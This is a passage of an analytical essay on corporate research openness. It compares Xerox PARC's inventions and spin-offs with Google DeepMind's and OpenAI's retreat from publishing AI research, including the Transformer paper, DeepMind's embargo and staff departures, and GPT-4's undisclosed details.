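The Alto began without formal approval. In September 1972, Butler Lampson and Chuck Thacker asked their colleague Alan Kay whether he had any money. Kay had about $250,000 set aside for other equipment, and they offered to build him a computer with it. A Xerox executive said a major hardware system would take 18 months, and Thacker bet he could do it in three. He and Ed McCreight started on November 22 and had a working machine on April 1, 1973, a little over four months later. By the end of 1976, about 200 Altos were in daily use.

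Much of what made the Alto famous came from elsewhere. Doug Engelbart had invented the mouse at SRI, a nearby research institute, and Ivan Sutherland had introduced windows at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) in the early 1960s. PARC's Diana Merry made the windows overlap, so that a small screen could hold several documents. Larry Tesler tried to prove that the mouse was a bad idea. He spent an hour teaching people off the street to edit text with cursor keys, then gave them a mouse, and within minutes they stopped using the keys.

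Ethernet, the network that linked the Altos, drew on a radio network at the University of Hawaii. A computer on Ethernet waits until the cable is clear and then sends its message. If two messages collide, each sender waits a random time and tries again. Robert Metcalfe and David Boggs spent a year making this work. PARC itself therefore benefited from research that universities and ARPA had already paid for.

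In August 1976 Xerox rejected PARC's proposal for a mass-produced Alto. Xerox eventually released the Star in 1981 for $16,995, and a system for three users with a network and printer cost over $100,000. Much as it did with copiers, Xerox used its own sales force to sell the Star as a complete system of Xerox technology, mainly to very large companies. IBM's much cheaper personal computer came out the same year.

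Kay thought that the 1976 decision harmed PARC's research as well as Xerox's sales. He had expected to throw the Altos away after three years and start again with machines ten times faster, but "there was no capital". Instead, the researchers spent their time trying to turn old work into products. They didn't finish the faster machine, the Dorado, until 1979, and in 1984 PARC still couldn't afford one for everybody. Exploratory research slowed because Xerox would not buy new equipment and because the researchers badly wanted to see people use what they had already made, not because of any publication rule.

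### How the laser printer repaid the laboratory

Gary Starkweather had the idea of using a laser to write an image onto a copier's drum while he worked at Xerox's laboratory near Rochester. His manager feared that nobody there would listen to him, so Goldman moved him to PARC. Starkweather built a prototype in 1972.

Xerox almost passed up the laser printer too. Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory wanted five of them, but an executive refused to let Xerox bid because it might lose $150,000 on repairs. In 1974 a committee was leaning towards a rival technology. Goldman took the heads of planning and marketing to California on a Monday night, had PARC's staff show them the printer, and brought them back in time for a meeting on Wednesday morning. The committee chose the laser, but Xerox insisted on building it into a new copier model and didn't release the product until 1977.

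Profits from the laser printer more than repaid everything Xerox spent on PARC in its first decade, according to IEEE Spectrum. It gives no figures, but Chesbrough and Rosenbloom also call laser printing a large and profitable new business. Digital Tonto's *How PARC Saved Xerox* says the laser printer became a multi-billion-dollar product and grew larger than the copier business. The printer succeeded at Xerox because the company made its money from pages, which the printer produced in huge numbers, and already knew how to sell such machines to large offices and keep them running.

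| Invention | What Xerox sold | Who else earned from it |
|---|---|---|
| The Alto's graphical interface | Star workstation (1981) | Apple, Microsoft |
| Ethernet | Linked word processors and printers (1979) | 3Com, SynOptics |
| Laser printer | High-speed printer (1977) | Hewlett-Packard |
| Interpress, a language for describing printed pages | A component of its own systems | Adobe |

### What PARC disclosed, and how

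PARC's researchers published relatively few papers in the centre's first five years. They seem to have been busy building things, and nobody in the interviews mentions a ban on publishing. Outsiders could also walk in. At a staff meeting in 1971, Goldman asked how PARC should report its results to the rest of Xerox, and praised a clever suggestion from a man who worked at Stanford's AI laboratory and had come along with friends.

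Stewart Brand, the creator of the *Whole Earth Catalog*, visited PARC and wrote about it for *Rolling Stone*. "Spacewar" (Brand, 1972) appeared on December 7 and described Kay's plans for a portable computer and the laboratory's aim of putting computing power in the hands of individuals. Xerox was furious, apparently more about its image than about its secrets. Alvy Ray Smith, who later worked at PARC, thought the company couldn't let people think its researchers were flakes. David Thornburg, who was there, remembered a clear warning that Xerox would close the laboratory if something similar happened again. PARC introduced badges around then, and by 1975 visitors had to pass a guard gate.

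Thacker and McCreight had begun the Alto only two weeks before the article came out. The overlapping windows, the working Ethernet and the first laser printer to serve a network of Altos all came later, during the years of tighter security and few papers. There is little sign in the record that restrictions on the press and visitors hurt invention at PARC. But the restrictions did not isolate the researchers, since Stanford staff and students still worked there as consultants.

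PARC's most complete disclosure was a later one, of simpler rules for designing computer chips, which Lynn Conway of PARC and Carver Mead of the California Institute of Technology worked out. In 1977 the method was untested and other engineers belittled it. Conway and Mead used PARC's equipment to print a textbook so polished that readers might take the method for established practice, and they used the ARPA network to spread the method. By 1985 more than 100 universities taught it, and engineers had used it to design thousands of different chips. Judged by what others built on it, the method was a breakthrough, and publication was essential to its success.

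Apple's visit in 1979 was closer to a business deal than a leak. Xerox had invested $1 million in Apple and wanted a closer partnership, and the Xerox executive in charge of the investment pressed PARC to give Jobs a detailed demonstration. IEEE Spectrum traces Apple's Lisa computer, the forerunner of the Macintosh, to that tour. Xerox's shares were eventually worth about $50 million, a good return but small compared with the business Apple built.

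To build what Jobs had seen, Apple hired Tesler in 1980 and later Kay and Dan Ingalls, who had programmed much of the Alto's display software. Charles Simonyi went to Microsoft. Many of those who left said they were tired of waiting for Xerox to sell their work.

Keeping a technology in-house could also lead researchers to leave. John Warnock and Chuck Geschke wanted Xerox to make Interpress an open standard, but Robert Adams, who ran the printing division, couldn't see how Xerox would make money by giving it away. After more than a year of argument, Warnock and Geschke left and founded Adobe, whose PostScript language grew out of the same work.

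### Chesbrough's 35 companies

Henry Chesbrough, a business scholar, traced 35 companies that came out of Xerox's research centres between 1979 and 1998 to sell technology developed there. He counted only new companies that at least one researcher left Xerox to join, so Apple and Microsoft are not on the list.

On June 20, 2000, two of the spin-offs were worth more than Xerox, which had a market value of about $13 billion. 3Com, which Metcalfe founded to sell Ethernet equipment, was worth $17 billion, and Adobe was worth over $15 billion. These values date from shortly after the peak of a boom in technology shares and reflect two decades of work that neither Xerox nor PARC paid for, so they are a poor measure of what Xerox gave up in 1979 when it licensed Ethernet to Metcalfe for $1,000. Xerox also had a good reason to grant the licence, because it used many DEC computers and wanted a common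 standard that would connect them to its own printers.

Chesbrough and Rosenbloom studied six of the 35 in detail. The founders of 3Com, Adobe and SynOptics all planned at first to sell complete systems, much as Xerox did, but switched to selling parts that worked with other companies' machines. Metaphor, which made software for searching company databases, kept to Xerox's approach, and IBM bought it for less than investors had put in. LiveWorks sold an electronic whiteboard and lost tens of millions of dollars. Documentum did well for Xerox, whose stake of more than 30% was worth nearly $100 million when Documentum reached a market value of $323 million in 1996. Chesbrough and Rosenbloom chose the six to illustrate different plans, so the pattern is only suggestive, and they note that some other spin-offs tried new plans and failed.

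*The governance and performance of Xerox's technology spin-off companies* (Chesbrough, 2003) compared how the full set of companies were run. They did better financially with more venture capitalists on their boards and worse with a Xerox insider as chief executive. Chesbrough's interviews suggest one reason is that Xerox's managers looked for customers close to its existing business, while outside investors looked more widely. But venture capitalists choose which companies to back, so they may simply have picked the better ones.

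Chesbrough argued that a large company could once profit from its discoveries and spend the profits on more research. Once researchers could leave and raise venture capital, he argued, the company that funded a breakthrough often earned little from it, and the start-up that did profit generally spent nothing on fundamental research. In *The Era of Open Innovation* (2003), he advised companies to license or spin off ideas they couldn't use and to buy ideas from outside. Trott, in *Open Innovation*, objects that the contrast between "closed" and "open" companies is a false dichotomy. PARC's history supports this objection, since PARC borrowed freely from universities while Xerox insisted on selling closed systems. DEC is one exception to the cycle Chesbrough described, since it joined Xerox and Intel in promoting Ethernet and later gave Taylor a research centre to run.

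### Did openness and freedom produce the inventions?

PARC provides much better evidence that researchers' freedom and access to outside ideas lead to breakthroughs than that publishing does. The Alto was built because three researchers could redirect $250,000 without asking headquarters, and its parts came from people who had shared their work. Few of PARC's own papers had appeared by then. Publishing helped later inventors elsewhere, as the chip-design textbook shows.

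Freedom may not be enough either. Paul Allen, a co-founder of Microsoft, later funded Interval Research as a private version of PARC, and Techdirt's *Spinning Off Xerox PARC* (2001) says that it failed spectacularly. PARC also had generous funding, exceptional recruits and good timing, as memory chips were just becoming available. The case for crediting freedom itself would be stronger if, among laboratories with similar staff and budgets, including forgotten ones, those with more freedom produced more work that others built on.

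### When the sponsor cannot collect

The competing lesson is that a company will stop paying for research if others get the returns. *Explicating Open Innovation* (Chesbrough and Bogers, 2014) traces this argument to the economists Richard Nelson (1959) and Kenneth Arrow (1962). Arrow reasoned that companies will fund less research than would be best for society.

A company compares a project's cost with its own share of the benefit. Suppose a project costs $100 million and should bring society $2 billion in benefits. A company that expects to keep 10% of the benefits gets $200 million and should go ahead. If it expects to keep 3%, it gets $60 million and should refuse, although society would gain twenty times the cost. Google faced a version of this problem after 2017, when other companies built products on its Transformer.

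By this test PARC was a good investment. Xerox kept a small share of the value, but the laser printer alone earned enough to cover PARC's first decade of costs. But Xerox's managers couldn't have known this beforehand, and if the 1974 committee had chosen the other technology, PARC might have looked like an expensive mistake.

Xerox can't provide evidence for the second lesson. That would take a company that cut its research because it could no longer profit from the results, while the rest of its business stayed healthy. A settlement with the Federal Trade Commission forced Xerox to license its copier patents, Japanese manufacturers entered the market, and its share of copier installations fell from 80% to 13%. According to strategy+business, top management missed the start of personal computing because it was preoccupied with defending copiers. Compulsory licensing directly reduced the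 income that paid for Xerox's research, which it had not done at Bell, so a shortage of money for PARC could reflect weak copier profits as easily as disappointment with the research.

Xerox funded PARC for a long time and owned it for more than fifty years. It made PARC a separate subsidiary in 2002 and handed it to SRI in 2023. Techdirt predicted that independence would bring pressure for profits and end much of the pure research. PARC began doing research for outside clients and met its yearly financial targets, according to Management Innovation eXchange's *Innovation as business*. But its income was uneven and hard to predict, which unsettled scientists who valued stability. In 2009 PARC changed its methods again to make the business more predictable.

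## Google: from the Transformer paper to the six-month embargo

Google paid for its AI research with profits from search advertising, much as Xerox paid for PARC with profits from copiers. In June 2017 it let eight researchers publish the Transformer paper and release its code. By April 2025 Google DeepMind had rules under which a similar paper could wait six months or never appear. Following one company through both periods avoids some of the problems of comparing Bell or Xerox with an AI lab, but Google's budgets and deadlines changed in the same years as its publication rules.

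### A small project across two departments

*Attention Is All You Need* (Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues, 2017) states in a footnote that its eight authors contributed equally and are listed in random order. Jakob Uszkoreit proposed replacing the kind of neural network then standard in translation and began testing the idea. Ashish Vaswani and Illia Polosukhin built the first models, and Noam Shazeer worked out much of the central mathematics. Niki Parmar and Llion Jones tried many variants. Łukasz Kaiser and Aidan Gomez rewrote the software, which greatly improved results and sped up the research.

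Most of the researchers worked in Google Brain or Google Research, two separate parts of the company, and Gomez was at the University of Toronto. The project seems to have grown much as projects did at PARC, where a researcher with an idea had to interest colleagues in it. The footnote doesn't mention managers, so it doesn't show whether anyone had to approve the work or how long they would have waited for a result.

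The research needed little computing power. The larger of the two main models trained for three and a half days on one machine with eight graphics processing units (GPUs), the chips that do most AI calculations. The smaller one took 12 hours. The paper compares 20 versions of the design. If the others each took about as long as the smaller model, training all 20 would have occupied that machine for about two weeks. The true total was higher, because Parmar alone tested "countless" variants, but a project of this size took few chips away from Google's products.

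### How attention works

Before 2017, the best translation systems used recurrent neural networks. These networks read a sentence one word at a time and update a running summary after each word. They can't compute the summary after word 50 until they have the one after word 49, so extra chips do little to speed up training on a long sentence, as *Deep Learning for Physicists* (2026) explains. Information about early words also tends to fade.

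Attention lets a model use information from any word in the text directly. For each word, the model computes three lists of numbers. The query describes what the word needs from the others, the key describes what the word can offer them, and the value is the information it passes on. The model compares one word's query with every word's key, turns the resulting scores into weights that add up to 1, and takes a weighted average of the values. The formula for all the words together is:

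Attention(Q, K, V) = softmax(QKᵀ / √dₖ) V

Q, K and V are tables of the queries, keys and values, and dₖ is the number of entries in each key. Dividing the scores by the square root of dₖ keeps them from growing so large that the model has trouble learning. The softmax function then turns the scores into weights. For example, if three words score 2, 1 and 0, they get weights of about 67%, 24% and 9%.

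Researchers had already added attention to recurrent networks, but Vaswani and colleagues removed the recurrent part. The model could then process all the words of a training sentence at once, which suits GPUs well. It runs eight attention calculations, called heads, in parallel, so that each can track a different relation between words. It also adds a signal for each word's position, since it would otherwise have no information about word order. The drawback is that the model compares every pair of words, so a text twice as long needs four times as many comparisons.

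The paper tested the design on English-to-German translation. The scores below use BLEU, which measures how closely a machine's translation matches human ones.

| System | BLEU score | Estimated training calculations |
|---|---|---|
| Google's earlier recurrent system, several models combined | 26.30 | 180 × 10¹⁸ |
| ConvS2S, one model | 25.16 | 9.6 × 10¹⁸ |
| ConvS2S, several models combined | 26.36 | 77 × 10¹⁸ |
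| Transformer, smaller model | 27.3 | 3.3 × 10¹⁸ |
| Transformer, larger model | 28.4 | 23 × 10¹⁸ |

The larger Transformer beat the previous best score by two points with less than a third of the computation. With little adjustment, it also did well at working out the grammatical structure of sentences, an early sign that the design could be useful for more than translation.

### What the paper took from published work

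Dzmitry Bahdanau, Kyunghyun Cho and Yoshua Bengio had introduced attention for translation in 2014. Other groups had used self-attention, in which the words of a text attend to each other, for reading comprehension and summarisation. Uszkoreit and three colleagues had published a model in 2016 that applied attention to a simpler task without a recurrent network.

Vaswani and colleagues also borrowed methods unrelated to attention. Residual connections, which came from image recognition, add each layer's input to its output and make deep networks easier to train. Dropout, which Srivastava and others published in 2014, switches off random parts of a network during training so that it doesn't just memorise its examples. In the paper's tests, removing dropout lowered the score by 1.2 points, while using one attention head instead of eight lowered it by 0.9. By this measure, a technique the team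 had read about in a journal mattered at least as much as multiple attention heads, one of the paper's main inventions.

If the earlier groups had kept these methods secret, the eight researchers would have had to invent them or do without.

### If Google had kept it secret

OpenAI released its first GPT model in June 2018, a year after Google published the Transformer paper. Google built its own Transformer model, BERT, and added it to its search engine in 2019, according to Márquez's *A Google Innovation Was Crucial for the GPT Models*. ChatGPT and OpenAI's later models through GPT-4.5 also use the Transformer design.

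Google probably couldn't have kept the method secret for long. When the paper appeared, Gomez was already at a university and Polosukhin listed no affiliation with Google, and others left later. *Why top AI talent is leaving Google's DeepMind* (Smith, 2023) counts twenty leading researchers on Google's milestone papers who left over eight years to start companies or join other labs. Confidentiality agreements might have slowed the leak, but researchers who left would still have known that the approach worked.

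Another group might have found the Transformer independently. A team at Facebook published ConvS2S in May 2017, a month before the Transformer paper. ConvS2S dropped recurrence, processed words in parallel and kept a form of attention, but it still relied on convolutions, which combine information from neighbouring words. DeepMind, then separate from Google Brain, had published another design without recurrence, ByteNet, in 2016. Vaswani and colleagues thank ByteNet's lead author, Nal Kalchbrenner, for comments and corrections.

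The design also didn't depend on getting every detail right. With only one attention head, it scored 24.9 on the team's development test, against 25.8 for the standard version, and changing how it marked word positions had almost no effect on the score. A rival who tried a cruder version would probably have seen its promise, and could have afforded the chips.

On the other side, there is evidence that few researchers were pursuing the right approach. *Attention Mechanism in Neural Networks* (2022) reports that after 2015 researchers mostly modified existing attention mechanisms or applied them to new tasks. The main ingredients had been public for about two years, but no one had combined them. Rediscovery within a few years still seems more likely than a ten-year wait, but this is a guess.

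Google's later six-month embargo would have delayed the Transformer paper until December 2017. Even if this had pushed back every later step by six months, ChatGPT would have appeared in mid-2023 instead of late 2022, and Google's head start would have been short compared with the five and a half years between the paper and ChatGPT. In 2023 Google adopted a stricter rule that papers should wait until the work was in a product. If the use of BERT in search had counted as the product, this rule would have delayed the Transformer paper by about two years. If Google had blocked the paper outright, the work would have stayed secret until someone leaked or rediscovered it.

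Managers might not have applied any of these rules to the Transformer paper. In 2017 it looked like an advance in translation, and a reviewer would have had to guess that it would matter to a chatbot five years later. An embargo on "strategic" papers delays work that managers recognise as valuable. Some breakthroughs may still be published without delay because nobody recognises them, provided that the company still pays for the research behind them.

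### What Google would have gained and lost

Keeping the Transformer secret would have helped Google most by preventing a competitor from using it against Google's search business. It is less clear that secrecy would have led Google to build a chatbot sooner. Google had the Transformer as early as anyone and far more computing power than OpenAI, yet Márquez writes that ChatGPT took it by surprise. One former DeepMind researcher told Smith that a large listed company worries a lot about releasing something imperfect. With a profitable search engine and no rival, Google might have had even less reason to take that risk. AT&T similarly hid its own answering machine to protect its telephone business.

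Google would also have lost the work that outsiders built on the design. OpenAI trained its first GPT on a large body of general text and then adapted it to particular tasks. BERT, which Google released four months later, used the same two stages, and its designers made one version the same size as GPT to compare the two directly. The main difference was that BERT learned to fill in missing words using the text on both sides, instead of predicting the next word as GPT did. Google might well have arrived at BERT anyway, since others were already training language models in two stages, but OpenAI's published model gave Google's researchers a result to compare theirs with.

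The most valuable lesson from outside was commercial. ChatGPT showed that hundreds of millions of people would use a chatbot, and Google responded by building Gemini, its own family of AI models. Google could have learned this without any papers from OpenAI, so publication by rivals is only one of the ways Google benefited from sharing the Transformer.

Publishing the Transformer paper benefited the public more clearly than it benefited Google. If Google had kept the design secret, fewer groups would have worked on it, and one of the main competitors that pushed Google to release its own models might have started years later. Whether Google was better off publishing depends mainly on how much search income it eventually loses to rivals, which nobody can know yet.

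### How Google restricted publication

Jeff Dean, Google's longtime head of AI, announced the first known change to the company's publication policy in February 2023, three months after ChatGPT launched. Slashdot's *Google Shared AI Knowledge With the World* excerpts the Washington Post's report on the change. Dean had run the research division like a university department, and it had published nearly 500 studies since 2019. At a quarterly meeting, he told staff that OpenAI had kept up with Google by reading its papers. Google would now share papers only after turning the work into products, according to two people who knew what was said.

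The reported reason for Dean's rule was competition, though Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, was warning the public at about this time that AI could do great harm, for example through fake images and videos. Google was also reorganising its AI teams to launch products faster.

In April 2023 Google merged Google Brain with DeepMind, the London laboratory it had bought in 2014 for $400 million. Until then DeepMind had worked largely independently. It had produced AlphaGo, which beat a champion at the board game Go in 2016, and AlphaFold, which predicts the three-dimensional shapes of proteins. A former employee told Smith that DeepMind had "bought academia" by hiring professors and graduates on the understanding that they would only do research. According to the start-up Zeta Alpha, DeepMind wrote 12% of the most-cited AI papers in 2022, a share that only Meta and the rest of Google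 exceeded.

The merger brought these researchers closer to the race with OpenAI. Dean's rule didn't originally cover DeepMind, because Dean ran a different part of the company, but DeepMind also tightened its rules over the next two years. The best-known account comes from the Financial Times, which interviewed seven current and former DeepMind research scientists in 2025. Slashdot's *DeepMind is Holding Back Release of AI Research* (2025), which reproduces part of the report, describes a six-month embargo on "strategic" papers about generative AI. Researchers often had to persuade several colleagues that a paper was worth publishing.

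DeepMind blocked some papers entirely, according to ITdaily. Some contained sensitive information about Gemini. Others described weaknesses in other companies' systems, and managers feared that publishing them would look hostile. Blocking papers about such weaknesses protects relations between companies more than it protects a technical lead, and it leaves users of those systems less informed.

One researcher told the Financial Times that they could not imagine DeepMind releasing the Transformer paper now. Another called being unable to publish "a career killer". Unhappy employees may be more likely to speak to a reporter, but DeepMind acknowledged that it had changed its policy.

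### DeepMind's reply

DeepMind answered that it still shared hundreds of papers a year and took part in the main AI conferences, according to TipRanks' *Google’s DeepMind Tightens AI Research Release amid AI Competition*. That is a fair reply to the claim that the lab has stopped publishing, but the number of papers doesn't measure how much useful knowledge the rules hold back, because a few papers can matter more than all the rest. Suppose a lab writes 400 papers a year and blocks ten, to use invented numbers. It still publishes 97.5% of its work, but other researchers may have had the most use for the ten it blocked, since managers block papers because competitors would find them useful.

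According to Joshua Berkowitz, DeepMind also argued that the new process saves researchers wasted effort by telling them early which work they will be able to publish. But an early decision can also affect what people choose to study. A researcher who learns that DeepMind won't publish work on a certain training method may pick another subject, especially if they hope to work at a university later.

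This is one way a publication restriction could reduce exploratory research inside the lab as well as outside it. It could also redirect such research, for example from language models to biology, where DeepMind has less to fear from competitors. We can't tell how often either happens, because no public record exists of the projects researchers dropped or never proposed.

### From AlphaFold to Gemini

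Google also moved people and computing power towards Gemini. ITdaily reports that teams working on commercial Gemini products had better access to resources than research teams. Google hasn't published how it divides its chips, so the size of this shift is unknown. In 2023 the industry newsletter SemiAnalysis called Google the most compute-rich company in the world, according to Smith. A shortage of chips for exploratory work at Google would therefore be due more to its priorities than to a limited supply.

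Researchers worried about this before DeepMind's publication rules became public. One former scientist told Smith in 2023 that he had left partly because he didn't know whether his fundamental research projects would survive the demand for commercial results. Sid Jayakumar, who spent seven years at DeepMind, said morale had fallen among people doing research far from products. But he approved of the change, and said he would have been more worried if DeepMind had kept its main focus on open-ended research.

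The AlphaFold team is the clearest example of people moving. More than 2 million researchers in 190 countries have used AlphaFold2, according to Sherwood News. John Jumper and Demis Hassabis, who co-founded DeepMind and ran it until 2026, received a share of the 2024 Nobel Prize in Chemistry for it. *Google DeepMind is losing its grip on elite AI talent* (Nolan, 2026) cites a Financial Times report from July 2026 that DeepMind had reassigned most of the original paper's authors over the previous year. Some went to projects related to Gemini, and others to enzyme design, genomics, nuclear fusion and Isomorphic Labs, the drug-discovery company DeepMind spun out in 2021.

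These moves are weaker evidence of a retreat from science than they may seem. AlphaFold2 had largely solved the team's original problem, so it made sense to reassign the team members, and several of their new subjects are also long-term science. It would help to know how many went to Gemini, and whether they wanted to.

Nolan also reports that 13 of the AlphaFold2 paper's 29 named authors have left DeepMind. The paper came out in 2021, so about 11% of the remaining authors have left each year. That could be high or ordinary for sought-after researchers, and judging it would require the rate for similar teams elsewhere. Jumper joined Anthropic in June 2026, and two other AlphaFold researchers, Jonas Adler and Alexander Pritzel, followed shortly after.

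### The August 2026 reorganisation

Shazeer, one of the Transformer's inventors and by then a leader of the Gemini project, left for OpenAI in the same week as Jumper. On August 5, Google announced that Hassabis would step down as DeepMind's chief executive. He became chairman of DeepMind and chief scientist of Alphabet, Google's parent company. Koray Kavukcuoglu, previously DeepMind's chief technology officer, now runs DeepMind day to day and reports to Pichai. In a memo to staff quoted in Axios' *Google DeepMind CEO Demis Hassabis is stepping aside*, he wrote that his main concern was finding "the clearest possible path to delivering on our ambitious Gemini roadmap".

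Dean left the same day to found Discovery Loop with three other senior Google researchers. He told the New York Times that leaving a public company gave him more freedom to pursue scientific discoveries, even where they didn't serve a company's financial interests. Google will invest in the new company and provide its computing, so it may profit from research it no longer directs, as Xerox did with some of its spin-offs.

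Nolan (2026), in *How stalled models, missed deadlines, and staff burnout led to the unraveling*, reports that three DeepMind engineers saw the change as a loss of independence and a shift of power from London to Google's headquarters in California. A Google spokesperson disputed this, saying that DeepMind would keep its own leadership and research autonomy. Hassabis's new role could give him more time for science, but he no longer runs the laboratory's daily operations, and the person who does has named Gemini as his priority.

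### What Zeki's figures measure

Zeki Data, a British company that tracks technical workers, tried to measure DeepMind's loss of staff. It followed 20,900 people in research and advanced engineering roles at ten companies, using public information it compiled in August 2026. It left out managers, executives, interns and people in customer-facing and non-technical jobs. Nolan gives the main results:

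| Measure | Earlier | Later |
|---|---|---|
| DeepMind's arrivals for each departure | about 12 (second quarter of 2023) | about 2 (third quarter of 2026) |
| DeepMind's share of such hires in Europe, the Middle East and Africa | 49% (2022–23) | 18.6% (2025–26) |

In 2025 there were 3 arrivals for each departure at Meta, 5.7 at OpenAI and 22 at Anthropic.

The first ratio can fall because more people leave or because a company hires fewer. A lab that hires 240 people and loses 20 has a ratio of 12. The ratio drops to 2 if departures rise to 120, or if hiring falls to 40 and departures stay the same. DeepMind's research and engineering staff still grew by about 27% a year, compared with 97% at OpenAI and 152% at Anthropic, which started from a much smaller base. The fall in DeepMind's share of European hiring is also partly due to this growth at its rivals, since DeepMind could have lost much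 of its share even if it had hired as many people as before.

In Zeki's data, experts in large language models and related systems made up 19.2% of the people who left DeepMind over the past year and 15.6% of those who joined. Nolan reports this as a net loss, but if about two people joined for each one who left, DeepMind gained about 31 of these specialists for every 19 it lost. Their number may therefore have risen even if their share of the staff fell.

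According to the same data, DeepMind gained ground in robotics and in machine learning for science, which doesn't fit the idea that it has abandoned everything except Gemini. Still, the figures count people, so a scientist who moves from a ten-year question to a one-year project stays in the same category. Counts of Bell Labs researchers didn't show a similar change there. Zeki also relies on public posts, so it may miss people without a public profile, and its data don't show why anyone left.

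### Why people left

Tom Hurd, Zeki's founder, pointed out that DeepMind's losses coincided with its tighter publication rules. Zeki's researchers think the rules may have weakened one of DeepMind's main attractions. The timing is poor evidence for this, because the merger, the shift to Gemini and the rise of OpenAI and Anthropic all happened in the same period. The ratio of 12 to 1 also comes from the spring of 2023, just after Dean restricted publication in Google's other research division.

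The people Nolan interviewed gave several other reasons:

- Competitors such as Meta and Microsoft offered very high pay. Google responded with large bonuses for some staff.
- OpenAI and Anthropic were still private companies, and employees hoped that their shares would make them rich once the companies went public.
- Google had fallen behind in coding. One engineer said that in 2025 it was too preoccupied with protecting search and beating OpenAI at chat. Its Gemini 3.5 Pro model missed three release dates.
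- Staff were exhausted. The same engineer described working 60-hour weeks for a long time.

Some had political objections. Alex Turner, a safety researcher, resigned in June 2026 over an agreement that let the US Department of Defense use Gemini on classified networks.

Over the past year, 25% of those leaving DeepMind joined Anthropic, 21% joined Meta and 14% joined OpenAI. Someone who left mainly to publish freely would have little reason to choose OpenAI, which had by then stopped explaining how it built its best models. These moves are better explained by pay, shares and the wish to work at a leading lab than by a search for openness. This may not hold for the remaining 40%, some of whom may have gone to universities or founded companies.

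These causes can also work together. Researchers will often accept lower pay in exchange for permission to publish, as Stern found among biologists. If DeepMind takes that permission away, a rival's higher salary becomes more tempting, even if the rival publishes no more. A researcher who leaves for this reason might truthfully say they left for the money. The publication rules could therefore have contributed to departures that look purely financial, but nobody has measured by how much.

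Not all researchers wanted more freedom from product work, and some found Google's slow releases as frustrating as others found its secrecy. Arthur Mensch, who left to co-found the French AI company Mistral, told Smith that DeepMind was "not innovative enough". Mistral released a language model within three months.

The exhausted engineers and missed release dates suggest that deadlines are a separate problem. Even if Google lifted every publication restriction, someone working 60 hours a week on the next Gemini release would have no time for an idea that might take four years.

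### The rules in late 2026

It is unclear whether the 2025 rules still apply in the same form. In late August 2026, Nolan repeated the Financial Times's April 2025 report of the six-month embargo and tougher internal review, but did not describe the current policy.

Google continues to publish research. In September 2026, Google DeepMind released a new weather model and AlphaGenome Atlas, which predicts the effect of every possible one-letter change in human DNA. Google Research (2026) has also posted work on language models, including studies of how they recall facts and how they can retain old knowledge while learning something new. These papers show that the rules don't cover all research on language models. However, a list of published work can't show how long each item was delayed or what is missing from the list.

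Google also opened the DeepMind Institute in September, a forum for its own and outside researchers to discuss the biggest questions about artificial general intelligence (AI that matches people across most tasks). Curi (2026), in *Google, DeepMind launch institute to explore AGI*, says the institute aims to make complex academic research accessible to the public. The forum could bring in useful ideas from outside, but it wouldn't replace a withheld paper on how to train a model.

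In a separate dispute, some DeepMind researchers in Britain are protesting against a clause in their contracts that bans them for life from criticising Google. *Google Researchers Protest Lifetime Gag They Say Could Silence Criticism* (IBTimes UK, 2026) reports that Google has removed the restriction on former employees from new hires' contracts but left existing contracts unchanged. Google says it doesn't apply the clause to people who have left, according to Radar Digital's *Google DeepMind* (2026). One employee quoted by Wilkins (2026), in *Google Staffers Say They're Being Silenced From Telling the Public the Truth*, thought the clause was meant to intimidate people even if a court wouldn't enforce it.

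The clause restricts opinions rather than research results, so a scientist could publish a new method and still be barred from calling the company's safety work inadequate. The clause also makes DeepMind's publication rules harder to study, because most of what is known about them comes from current and former staff who spoke anonymously, and those with the most to say may have signed it.

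## OpenAI: closed methods and competition for computing power

Google's managers restricted publication partly because OpenAI had learned so much from Google's papers. OpenAI itself started with a promise to publish, but had mostly abandoned that promise by 2023. The public figures on OpenAI's computing power are better than those on Google's, which makes it easier to distinguish the effects of secrecy from those of a chip shortage.

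### From a promise to publish to an unexplained model

In December 2015, OpenAI introduced itself as a nonprofit with no shareholders to satisfy (OpenAI, 2015). It said it would strongly encourage its researchers to publish "papers, blog posts, or code" and would share any patents with the world. According to Fortune (2015), the founders were apparently concerned that commercial interests guided even published AI research.

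In an early mission statement, written when it had 60 researchers and engineers, OpenAI said it would focus on long-term research and would "not keep information private for private benefit", though it expected to eventually set up formal processes for keeping some things private. By that standard, OpenAI could keep research secret because it was dangerous, but not to gain an advantage over competitors. It cited danger in 2019, when it released its model GPT-2 in stages.

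The paper on GPT-3, *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (2020), still gave other researchers enough detail to estimate the computing power needed to repeat the work. It lists the sizes, layers, batch sizes and learning rates of eight models, from 125 million to 175 billion parameters, and states that each one trained on 300 billion tokens (words or pieces of words). By a common rule of thumb, training takes about six calculations per parameter per token, so the largest model needed about 6 × 175 billion × 300 billion, or 3 × 10²³ calculations. That is about 14,000 times the estimate for the larger Transformer of 2017, and few groups could afford it. But the smallest model needed only about ten times as much as that Transformer, so a university could train it with the published settings and compare results. OpenAI kept GPT-3's weights private and sold access to the model.

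Three years later, the *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) described GPT-4 as a Transformer that OpenAI had trained to predict the next token and then adjusted using human feedback. It gave no further details of the model's size, hardware, data or training method, citing "both the competitive landscape and the safety implications" of such models. OpenAI planned to give more details to outsiders who could advise it on weighing these concerns against the scientific value of openness.

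Ilya Sutskever, then OpenAI's chief scientist, told The Verge that both reasons were "self evident", according to downes.ca. Boucher, in *Incoming hot take on this Verge article*, quotes him on the company's earlier openness: "We were wrong. Flat out, we were wrong." Sutskever expected AI to become so powerful that giving it away would be unwise. Boucher objected that this is also an argument against letting a profit-seeking company control it. Sutskever's argument is stronger for withholding weights than for withholding a description of the model. Anyone can misuse weights directly, but GPT-4's parameter count would mainly have helped people who could afford to train a rival.

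Outsiders had to guess what OpenAI had left out. *Fundamentals of Generative Large Language Models and Perspectives in Cyber-Defense* (2023) first used published scaling laws, which relate a model's size to the amount of text it needs, and arrived at about 28 trillion tokens, some 60 times the text available when OpenAI trained GPT-3. A second calculation assumed a mixture of experts, in which only part of the model works on each token, and gave a more realistic 2 trillion tokens and about 1.1 trillion parameters. The estimated amount of text therefore differed by a factor of 14 depending on whether the model was a mixture of experts, which OpenAI had not disclosed.

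### The hidden reasoning of o1

OpenAI announced its model o1 in September 2024. Before answering a question, o1 writes out a long series of steps called a chain of thought. OpenAI taught it to do this well through reinforcement learning, in which a model makes many attempts and training strengthens whatever earned a reward. The announcement, *Learning to reason with LLMs* (2024), reports that o1 solved 74% of the problems in that year's AIME, a US high-school mathematics contest, with one attempt per problem, while the earlier model GPT-4o solved 12%. o1's scores rose steadily with more reinforcement learning and more time to think.

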